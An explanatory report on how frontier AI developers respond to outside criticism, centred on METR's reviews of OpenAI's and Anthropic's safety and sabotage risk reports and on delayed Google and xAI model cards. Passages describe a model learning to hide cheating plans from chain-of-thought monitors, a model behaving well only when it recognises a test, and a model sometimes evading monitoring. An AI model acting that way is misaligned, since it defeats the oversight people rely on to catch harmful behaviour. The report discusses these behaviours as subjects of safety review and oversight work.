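# Do frontier AI developers act on outside criticism of their safety practices?

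## Who criticises AI developers, and how to tell whether criticism changed anything

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, write up the results and decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Academics, campaigners, legislators, journalists and former employees have criticised nearly every part of this process, and the companies have sometimes changed what they do. It is usually harder to tell whether criticism caused a change than whether a change happened, because the answer depends on what the company would have done anyway.

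### The practices under criticism

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a model card (some companies say "system card") describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Critics care most about the tests for dangerous capabilities, in which the developer or a contractor tries to find out whether the model could, for example, give real help to someone making a biological weapon or break into computer networks.

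A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework was the point at which a model could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

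METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' risk reports, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and companies began publishing them that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments"), which four more companies have since joined. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve frameworks published by December 2025. They differ a good deal. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight commit the developer to halting development if a model's safeguards are inadequate for its dangers.

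Until 2026, publishing and following a safety framework was mostly voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and publish and justify any material change within thirty days. The European Union's code of practice sets similar requirements for companies that sign it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks were still limited in early 2026, partly because the frameworks were new and no standard audit existed.

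### The critics and their leverage

The political economist Baron (2012) divides activists into two kinds, and AI companies face many of both. Confrontational activists threaten to run a harmful campaign against a company unless it changes, while cooperative ones use their expertise to show it what a change would bring.

The cooperative critics, such as METR and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models, mostly work by invitation. They carry out external review, which means assessing a developer's tests or risk report with the help of non-public material from the developer. They have leverage because they have seen what other outsiders have not, and because a company benefits from being able to say they looked. This leverage is fragile. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 companies took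 part voluntarily, contracts were confidential, and evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. (Some of its authors work for bodies that could expect to do the auditing it recommends, including METR, so they have an interest in the recommendation.) A developer can also ask for redaction, the removal of passages from a report before publication. It should be harder to withhold information from an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with continuing access to its systems and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

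Developers seldom invite academics and independent testers to test their models, and most of these critics have the same access as any customer. They can still demonstrate flaws, and a company will find a working demonstration harder to dismiss than an argument. Some developers pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws. Because probing a model for flaws can break its terms of use, testers have asked for a safe harbour, a promise from the developer not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.

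Campaigners, signatories of open letters, publishers of scorecards and journalists usually have no access and no power to compel anyone, so they rely on publicity. They can make a company look bad to customers, investors and the engineers it hopes to hire, and users can add pressure by cancelling their subscriptions. Legislators and regulators are the only critics who can force a change, and a company may well change its practices before they act.

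Outside critics also include former employees and staff at rival companies, who both have an insider's knowledge. Former employees know how the company behaves in private, though an exit agreement may stop them from talking about it. Staff at rival companies know how to run the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, and Brundage and colleagues count this among the promising early examples of outside assessment. Rivals have an obvious commercial interest in criticising each other, but their criticism can still be correct.

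### Five outcomes

A company can react to a criticism in five ways:

- *Adoption.* The company does what the critic asked.
- *Partial adoption.* It does some of what the critic asked, or does it in a weaker form.
- *Symbolic response.* It issues a statement or document that answers the criticism and leaves the practice as it was.
- *No response.*
- *Reversal of an earlier promise.* It withdraws or weakens a commitment that it had already made.

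OpenAI's recent plan for embedded evaluators is a case of partial adoption. Chief executive Sam Altman said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot programme that followed looked much more restrictive, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Journalists use "reversal" more loosely. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) describes Anthropic backing down. The company was giving its critics something they wanted, so the case belongs under full or partial adoption.

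The hardest distinction to draw is between partial adoption and symbolic response. A useful test is whether anyone inside the company will do anything differently when the next model comes out. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) applies a similarly strict standard to promises that AI companies made to the US government. Apple got no credit for outside red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) because it had described projects with external participants but not a detailed testing regime. Asking 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for a model earned Anthropic no credit for public education, because it taught the public nothing about AI. But the scores rest on public evidence, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would score the same as one that broke it.

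### Four checks for cause

A company can do exactly what a critic recommended without the critic having had any influence. Four checks help to tell the difference.

A change that came before the criticism cannot be its effect. If the change came afterwards, a short gap is better evidence of influence than a long one, because after a year so much else has happened in the industry that the order of events proves very little.

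If a company says plainly that it made a change in response to a named review, that is about the best evidence an outsider can get that the criticism had an effect. However, a company could also credit a friendly reviewer for a change it had already decided to make. Silence is much weaker evidence that criticism had no effect, since companies have reasons to stay silent either way.

The third check is how closely the change matches the request. A critic who asks for "more transparency" can claim almost any later publication as a success. But if a critic asks a company to state how many attempts it gave the model at each task, and the next model card includes that number, coincidence is unlikely.

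Finally, something other than the criticism could explain the change. The usual alternatives are a law, an incident or a competitor's move. The company could also have planned the change already, and outsiders rarely know a company's plans.

An invented example shows how the checks work together. In a public letter on 1 March, a nonprofit asks a developer to publish the results of its biological-weapons tests with every release, let an outside body repeat those tests, and give staff a way to take safety concerns straight to the board. On 12 April the developer announces that it will publish the test results, but it does nothing about the other two requests. A state law that takes effect on 26 April would have required it to publish the results anyway.

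The company adopted one of the three requests, so the outcome is partial adoption. The timing fits a response to the letter and a response to the law equally well, because a company with a deadline on 26 April would be finishing its preparations around 12 April. The announcement thanks "the wider community" without naming anyone, so it doesn't show whether the letter had any influence. Comparing what was published with what was requested may help. Suppose the law requires a summary of the results, while the letter's request was for the full results, including failed attempts. A company that publishes only a summary has just complied with the law. If it also publishes the failed attempts, legal compliance doesn't explain that addition, but the letter might.

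So the letter brought publication forward by two weeks at most, and it may deserve credit for any detail that goes beyond the statute. The developer did not act on the two requests that had no law behind them, which suggests that the letter had little influence on its own. But if the nonprofit also campaigned for the law, its criticism may have worked through the legislature.

### What the public record leaves out

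These checks work only on what becomes public, and much does not. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then dealt with. These may be the clearest cases of outsiders changing something, but model cards often leave out the details of such work, and some do not name the evaluators. Reviewers can also have reasons not to publish their criticism. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is an outside assessment of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes. The reviewers found important gaps, but warned that publishing such criticism could discourage companies from sharing these documents again.

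Companies' own accounts of their changes are patchy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with what each company had published about the revision. Companies gave some account of eight revisions, which contained 392 material changes to commitments. For 64 per cent of these changes, the account did not tell readers what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30 per cent if vague mentions are counted as disclosure. On the stricter measure, companies failed to identify a larger share of the changes that loosened a commitment (70 per cent) than of those that tightened one (52 per cent). OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the next version of its framework kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and its twelve-item list of changes did not mention the difference.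 xAI published no account of any of its revisions.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because language models did much of the coding and all of the reliability checks, and no second person coded independently. Zhu also declines to infer any intent to conceal. Still, if a company does not say what it changed, it probably will not say who persuaded it to make the change.

Campaigners distort the record in the opposite direction. They have members and donors to satisfy, so they have an incentive to claim credit for changes that were coming anyway. *Going Head to Head* (Baron 2003) observes that people generally remember the boycotts that worked, while most boycotts probably fail. It also points out that influence can be undercounted. The US Congress rewrites bills because it expects a presidential veto, so counting vetoes understates the president's power. Companies likewise change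 their policies early to avoid becoming a target, which leaves no campaign to record. Nobody knows the net effect of these errors. An estimate based on press coverage alone would be unfair to quiet technical reviewers, since the public record probably undercounts their successes and overcounts those of loud campaigns.

### When companies in other industries gave way

Economists and sociologists have studied the same problem for decades in industries with longer records. *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) supplied the basic theory. Private politics is the attempt to change a company's practices without going through the law, and activists' influence comes from the possibility that the public will support them. The theory also distinguishes three motives for a company's good behaviour that can look alike from outside, which are profit,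 altruism and the activist's threat.

Baron argues that activists do best with an issue that is simple, morally compelling and attractive to the media, and with a target that sells to consumers who can easily switch brands. Shell met all these conditions in 1995, when it planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, in the Atlantic or the waters around Britain. Greenpeace activists occupied the platform on 30 April with journalists alongside. By June, sales at Shell's German petrol stations had dropped by 20 to 30 per cent, and that month the company abandoned its plan. In September Greenpeace admitted that its estimate of 5,000 tons of oil sludge on board was wrong, and apologised. Shell's figure was about 100 tons. Because a company can yield to a critic who has important facts wrong, a concession is not proof that the criticism was sound.

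Single cases like this one cannot show how often companies give way. King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) looked at boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies conceded more often when a boycott drew heavy media attention, especially if their reputation had already declined. In a related study of 133 boycotts of 177 companies, about a quarter of the boycotts won a concession, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). That share is almost certainly too high for boycotts in general, because the study leaves out those that no newspaper reported.

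Boycotts seem to work through their effect on a company's reputation. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King explains that the typical boycott does little to sales, and that media attention predicts success better than the number of people who sign a petition. In the boycott study, share prices fell by an average of 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage. BYU News' *Stock prices drop when protests make headlines* reports that King and the sociologist Sarah Soule found a similar effect for protests over a 28-year period, with prices dropping by 0.4 to 1.0 per cent regardless of the protest's size.

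Companies can respond to criticism by publicising their good deeds as well as by making concessions. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) examined 221 cases of a company facing a boycott, pairing each with a company of similar size and standing that faced none. It counted press releases about good deeds (charity, disaster relief, environmental projects) in the six months before and after the boycott began. The average for the boycotted companies rose from 2.4 to 3.4, while the comparison group showed no such rise. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12 per cent higher rate of these press releases. None of the later press releases mentioned the boycott. The study did not measure how many of these companies also changed the practice at issue, but it shows that a burst of good news after criticism is weak evidence of reform.

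Such defensive gestures may make companies more receptive to later demands. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* follows companies that activists target repeatedly. These companies respond defensively at first, for example by setting up a board committee on social responsibility, and become more receptive over time.

### Predictions for AI developers

Most of this evidence comes from large, publicly traded American companies before 2010, and the safety of an AI model is harder to put on a poster than a sinking oil platform. With that caveat, the research suggests what to expect:

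1. Complaints that ordinary users understand and newspapers repeat should move companies faster than technical critiques, whatever the merits of either.
2. Symbolic responses should be most common where the publicity is heaviest, and companies should seldom name the critic.
3. Invited reviewers should win specific changes to tests and reports. They should have less success with demands that would delay a release, because they need the company's goodwill to be invited back.
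4. A company with a reputation for safety has more to lose and should concede sooner. There is a competing prediction, though. McDonnell and King found that highly regarded companies which had already advertised many good deeds reacted less, apparently because they felt protected. Anthropic, which has built its public image on safety, could fit either description.
5. Some symbolic responses should turn into real ones after a year or more, once a published framework or a review programme gives later critics a promise to hold the company to.

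## METR's reviews of safety reports by OpenAI and Anthropic

Invited reviewers rarely publish a full account of what they asked for, but METR's accounts in four reviews were nearly complete. The first review covered tests on an OpenAI model from August 2025, and the last, in May 2026, covered part of an Anthropic risk report. Each review records METR's objections and at least some of the company's answers. The companies made many changes in response, but mostly to documents. Changes to how they train, test or monitor their models are harder to find, and one of the clearest did not last.

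### Why OpenAI attacked its own model

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. OpenAI can cut off a ChatGPT user who asks for help with a weapon, but it cannot cut off someone running a downloaded copy. That person can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on new examples, which can make it stop refusing dangerous requests or give it skills it lacked on release.

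OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company trained the model as a determined attacker might, because testing it only as released would miss what such an attacker could turn it into. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then trained one copy for biology, with web browsing and data from human experts, and another for hacking, on practice exercises in breaking into software. OpenAI wanted to find out whether either copy would reach "High", a capability threshold in its safety framework. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither did.

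According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company asked outsiders to review the method of this experiment rather than repeat it, because the necessary equipment and expertise hardly exist outside the large AI companies. OpenAI invited METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper on the method, details of the training data, and results from a trial run on an older model, o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors.

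OpenAI set the limits of the review. According to METR, a recommendation was in scope only if it was relevant to catastrophic risk, if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, and if it concerned additional evaluations or elicitation (the effort to draw out everything a model can do). An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed suggestions about safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. These limits make OpenAI look somewhat more receptive to recommendations than it would without them, since developers accept small requests more often than large ones.

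### METR's seventeen recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model reads a laboratory procedure containing a serious mistake, learns how the experiment turned out, and has to explain how to fix the procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA. A model's ProtocolQA score could therefore determine whether OpenAI rated it High.

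OpenAI then ran the attack on gpt-oss-120b with the reviewers' comments in hand. METR compared the published paper with its six urgent requests:

- *Check that the ProtocolQA results are robust.* An earlier version of the test had overstated performance. OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models.
- *Train the model on biology data that more closely resembles ProtocolQA.* OpenAI added a set of laboratory protocols into which o3 had deliberately inserted errors.
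- *Plot how biology and hacking scores rise when the model gets more computing time or more attempts.* METR found such a plot for one test and counted the request as met. OpenAI's model card mentions plots for both fields.
- *State what computing power, expertise and data a low-resource attacker would have.* The paper defines this.
- *Separate refusals from failures.* A model that declines to answer gets a low score even if it knows the answer. OpenAI published results for a version that it had trained only to stop refusing.
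- *Give clear criteria for rating a model High.* OpenAI met this request only in part.

METR's tally by category looks like this:

| Category | Urgent recommendations implemented | All recommendations implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |

OpenAI therefore implemented five of the six recommendations that METR had marked as urgent and three of the other 11, or eight of 17 in total. METR reports that OpenAI claimed to have implemented nine. The difference is probably the request for criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR lists as partially addressed.

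OpenAI's model card reports that the reviewers together made 22 recommendations and that the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled urgent. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's figures. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, which would leave SecureBio and Kang with five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping requests or counted urgency differently. The card doesn't list who made each recommendation, so readers can't resolve the discrepancy.

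The card gives more detail on the three urgent requests that OpenAI turned down. The first was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap. The second was to let the model make several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best one. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little further gain. The third was to include a comparison with closed models. OpenAI thought this would be uninformative because those models already answered nearly all of the harmless stand-in questions.

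The reviewers almost certainly caused the changes. They commented on a draft, the final experiment included specific things they had asked for, and OpenAI credits their feedback with changing the fine-tuning process. All this happened within weeks. The extra training data and the repaired test improved the experiment itself, because they made the simulated attack stronger before the model was released. Defining the attacker's resources improved only the write-up.

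### The thresholds OpenAI did not share

In requesting clear criteria, METR wanted OpenAI to say what would count as failing, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat to be rated High. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" covering test results, threat models, available safeguards and more. METR gave OpenAI partial credit for explaining that it included ProtocolQA because the test measures an error-spotting skill that the other tests don't measure.

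METR raised the matter again after the paper was published. This time OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability. It did not say what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. Preregistration is meant to prevent developers from changing thresholds after seeing the results, but outsiders who have never seen the thresholds have to trust that they weren't changed. As a compromise, METR suggested that developers in future show any updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests.

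Unlike the other five requests, publishing fixed criteria would have meant changing how OpenAI makes its decisions, because its framework expressly allows for holistic judgement. The model card describes broader changes to the criteria as out of scope for the release.

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. In the passage about thresholds, METR originally described differences between the published paper and the draft it had seen. OpenAI asked METR to remove this description, saying that drafts are confidential, and METR did. METR says that none of its conclusions changed. Comparing the draft with the final paper gives the most direct evidence of what a review achieved, and this comparison concerned the one urgent request that OpenAI had not fully met. OpenAI's reason would apply to any such comparison, so there is no need to suspect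 that it singled out an awkward passage, but keeping drafts confidential makes the effect of outside review harder to see.

### Anthropic's training and the models' written reasoning

In summer 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot "sabotage risk report" on Claude Opus 4, a model already in public use. METR received a draft to review on 20 August. The report assesses the risk that the model will take harmful actions on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concludes that this risk is very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), dated 28 October, agrees with that conclusion.

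The review's most important result came from a checklist of the assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend. METR asked Anthropic to confirm each one. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Staff and automated monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and the monitors will find nothing.

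Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the written reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

In the published report, Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that "internal miscommunications" on the subject came to light only in response to METR's questions, and says that the work with METR "helped accelerate some changes in our practices". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, likewise credit the two review teams (METR and an internal one) with supporting changes to training that should make written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. This is strong evidence of influence, because Anthropic named its critic, described its own mistake and said what it did next.

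The word "accelerate", though, suggests that Anthropic was already heading that way. The company says it had moved away from such pressure in two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Both came out before the review ended, so much of the work on them may have preceded METR's questions. A few METR staff had commented informally on earlier drafts, however, so their influence could have started before August. Researchers from several AI companies had also published a position paper urging care with written reasoning. Anthropic states in its report that it has no strict policy against this kind of pressure. METR probably deserves full credit for exposing the error and part of the credit for the change in training.

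The change did not last. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) collects Anthropic's later disclosures. A technical error exposed the written reasoning to the scoring system in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error affected far fewer episodes for Opus 4.6. Comments below the essay add that 7.8 per cent of episodes were affected for Opus 4.7, and far fewer for Opus 4.8.

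It is unclear how much harm this did. One commenter argues that the affected tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, reward only the result, so the reasoning could not have influenced the score. The reply is that the scoring model may well have penalized reasoning that openly stated an intention to cheat. The essay also points out that Anthropic's risk reports no longer rely heavily on written reasoning, and it praises the company for disclosing the errors at all. But it guesses that a check that caught most of the errors would have taken only a couple of person-weeks to build. Anthropic changed its plans after METR's questions, but it apparently didn't build a reliable way to make sure its engineers followed them.

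Even a good review can miss this kind of error, because a reviewer who works from documents and the company's answers depends on the company to find its own mistakes. In 2025, METR's question prompted Anthropic to investigate. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 risk report in February and March 2026, but neither version of its review mentions the larger error, which Anthropic disclosed with Mythos Preview.

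METR tried to reduce this dependence. In 2025 it asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to compare their accounts with the company's. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, who contradicted nothing substantial in the company's account. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4.

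Anthropic also revised the report's argument. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR defines a significant issue as one that casts real doubt on a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion. Anthropic and METR resolved more issues than the drop suggests, because some of those in the published version were new. METR did not list the issues it had removed, so the public can't tell which arguments Anthropic fixed.

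### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

METR fixed this problem in its next review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has two versions, one for the risk report Anthropic sent on 11 February 2026 and one for the 3 March revision. Each has an appendix listing every issue METR dropped between the two. OpenAI had treated this kind of comparison as confidential.

METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, and sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February. Six days later Anthropic sent back a revised report. METR then removed two significant issues from its review, along with six minor ones and one already settled in private correspondence.

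Both significant issues were gaps in Anthropic's argument. In arguing that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals, Anthropic had looked for their origin mainly in reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model is rewarded for good results. METR objected that such goals could also come from other stages. It also wanted Anthropic to specify which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, ideally in a testable form. The minor issues were similar. For example, Anthropic had combined the claim that people would notice harmful instructions spreading from one copy of the model to many others with the claim that no catastrophe would follow if they didn't.

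After the revision, METR rated the reasoning behind the claim about dangerous goals as sufficient, though it had previously found significant issues with it. METR's criticism very likely prompted the revisions, since they came after it and closely matched its objections, and METR states that Anthropic revised the report in response.

Six of the eight significant issues and nine of the 15 minor ones remained. METR's main worry was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. Much of Anthropic's evidence came from artificial scenarios, and a model that recognises them as artificial might behave well only in those scenarios. METR also wanted direct measurements of how well the model could reason without revealing what it was doing. METR's early results suggested that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring when its written reasoning was switched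 off.

METR's nine recommendations are identical in both versions. One was to extend the automated monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 per cent of use to nearly all of it. Others were to test the company's monitoring and code-review systems by attacking them, and to set aside some tests that nobody may use to improve the model. It would be unfair to count these as refusals, because Anthropic had less than a week between METR's draft and its own revision. That was enough time to rewrite an argument but not to run most new experiments.

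Anthropic could have fixed at least one of the remaining issues without running an experiment. Its 2025 report had said that its conclusions depended on the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. The 2026 report left this assumption out. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, but the March version still did not include it.

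Criticism can also disappear because the company persuades the reviewer. METR withdrew or downgraded several of the listed issues after Anthropic explained things privately. Some of these explanations never reached the risk report, so readers have to trust that they were good ones. In one case, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on whether the model could carry out a hidden side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at such tasks than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about the rest of Anthropic's experiments.

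When METR (2026) announced the two reviews, it said it expected the public risk report to be updated to match the content of the March version.

### A missing answer in a survey of sixteen

METR's third review for Anthropic, published in May 2026, covered a different risk, that AI could automate research and development and so dangerously speed up progress, including in AI itself. In its general risk report of February 2026, Anthropic had judged the risk of a catastrophe from this to be very low. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6.

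The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. Five participants at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic followed up with the five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its March review, METR had already objected that a similar statement somewhat overstated the results and that the follow-up might have pressured the five, but it still believed that all five had changed their answers.

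After seeing more of the survey material, METR found that the account was wrong. One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, some of them only after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

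METR sent Anthropic two versions of this review as well, on 27 April. The original covers the risk report as it then stood. The updated version omits the complaint about the missing answer and a minor one about the report dropping the word "modest" from its description of the question, because METR expected Anthropic to correct both. In its announcement, METR (2026) still said it expected these corrections. If Anthropic made them, the changes to one sentence and one adjective took about two months from the start of the review on 6 March.

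The larger problem was the survey itself. Its lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at one in a thousand. The form introduced the key question by asking about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR had also found in its own research that programmers were poor judges of AI's effect on their work. And it thought Anthropic was asking about the wrong threshold, since AI that did all the experiments could speed up progress enormously even while humans still chose the direction.

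All of these objections also appear in the updated review. METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and an answer option for a chance below 1 per cent. It also suggested tracking other signs of acceleration, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

METR was more critical than in the earlier reviews. It would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. The review also came late. Anthropic had announced the more capable Mythos Preview by May, and METR states that its review does not apply to that model.

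### Who decides what a reviewer may publish

All four reviews depended on confidential material, and in every case the company could check METR's text before publication. The terms and their effects were as follows:

| Review | The company's power | What METR changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | Approval of the text | Removed a comparison with an earlier draft |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Review of the text before publication | Nothing |
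| Anthropic, March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | Reworded one minor issue about the training of Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing |

METR says none of these edits affected its conclusions, and its reviews are critical enough to make that believable. But a veto can do harm even if a company never uses it, because a reviewer who wants to publish has a reason to choose softer words. A veto also distorts the record, since the public can't read a review that a company blocked. Anthropic reduced this risk in 2026 by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If the review had not appeared, people would have asked why. METR says it wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

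OpenAI's standard terms are stricter on paper. In November 2025 the company published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts require testers to get written approval before they publish, and treat both results from unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

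Anthropic gave METR the unusual role of publicly reviewing the redactions in the company's two sabotage reports. METR saw the full text of both and assessed whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions were accurate, whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they hid anything that mattered to METR's disagreements. It found the redactions reasonable on the whole.

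Anthropic also made a small change after METR recommended in 2025 that it summarise some redacted evidence about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models. The final report says that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, but doesn't include the estimate. It also adds some detail on the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. In 2026 METR had a minor complaint about one of the five redactions, which Anthropic had justified by public safety alone. METR thought the label should also mention operational security. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside.

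### Reviews after release

OpenAI's reviewers influenced the tests on gpt-oss-120b before anyone could download it. METR's reviews for Anthropic all concerned models that were already public. Opus 4.6 had been in use for weeks by the time of the March review, and METR admitted that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without that experience. It was sensible to use that evidence, but the public had already been exposed to the risk that the review was supposed to assess. METR was never in a position to ask for a delay, because OpenAI had excluded that question from the review and Anthropic had already released its models, so these cases can't show whether an invited reviewer could obtain one.

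Anthropic published its next general risk report on 14 August 2026. It is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). By then, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the company's board, had the power to request an external review of these reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) noted that the Trust had not used this power and urged it to do so at least for the next report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also reported later that summer that the Trust had not used the power. It is unclear whether the Trust has requested a review since then. In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access, which might make such a request less important if it extends to the risk reports.

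A review could have examined several parts of the August report. According to thezvi, the report describes further cases in which training had exposed the models' written reasoning to grading, the subject of METR's first checklist. It also includes a scored test of how far Anthropic's models can substitute for its researchers, on which the strongest internal model reached 62.8 per cent. That test seems closer to the evidence METR wanted than a survey of 16 people, though thezvi's account doesn't say whether METR's criticism influenced it. The report does include a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which had access to an incident that the company redacted from the public version.

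## Missing and late safety reports at Google and xAI

In 2025, Google and xAI each released their most capable model without a report on its safety tests. Google published its report three weeks later, and xAI took six weeks. Both companies had promised governments that they would be open about such tests. By November, both were publishing a report on the day of a major release. Critics can claim some of the credit, but new laws followed soon after the criticism and may also have influenced the companies.

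### What the companies promised in Seoul

Google and xAI were among the sixteen companies that accepted the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the summit, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). (Some press reports on the later dispute put the summit in February 2024, which is wrong.) AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. These promises matter most here:

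- *Assessment before release.* Companies assess a model's risks before they deploy it, and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" (paragraph I).
- *Public transparency.* They show the public how they are keeping the commitments, unless this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society (paragraph VII).
- *Outside involvement.* They explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing risks (paragraph VIII).
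- *A deadline.* The promised safety framework was due before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

The companies also agreed to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly, but with no deadline. The phrase "if at all" lets a company comply by announcing that no outsider took part. The commitment to share sensitive details with governments gives priority to the "home government", meaning that of the country where a company has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, so the company never clearly promised to give its models to UK AISI. Under paragraph VIII, however, it can't easily refuse to say whether it has done so.

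### Gemini 2.5 Pro arrives without a report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival systems by "meaningful margins". It published nothing about safety tests. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who headed the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release "experimental" and would publish a model card when the model was ready for its full launch. TIME later pointed out that Google had by then offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

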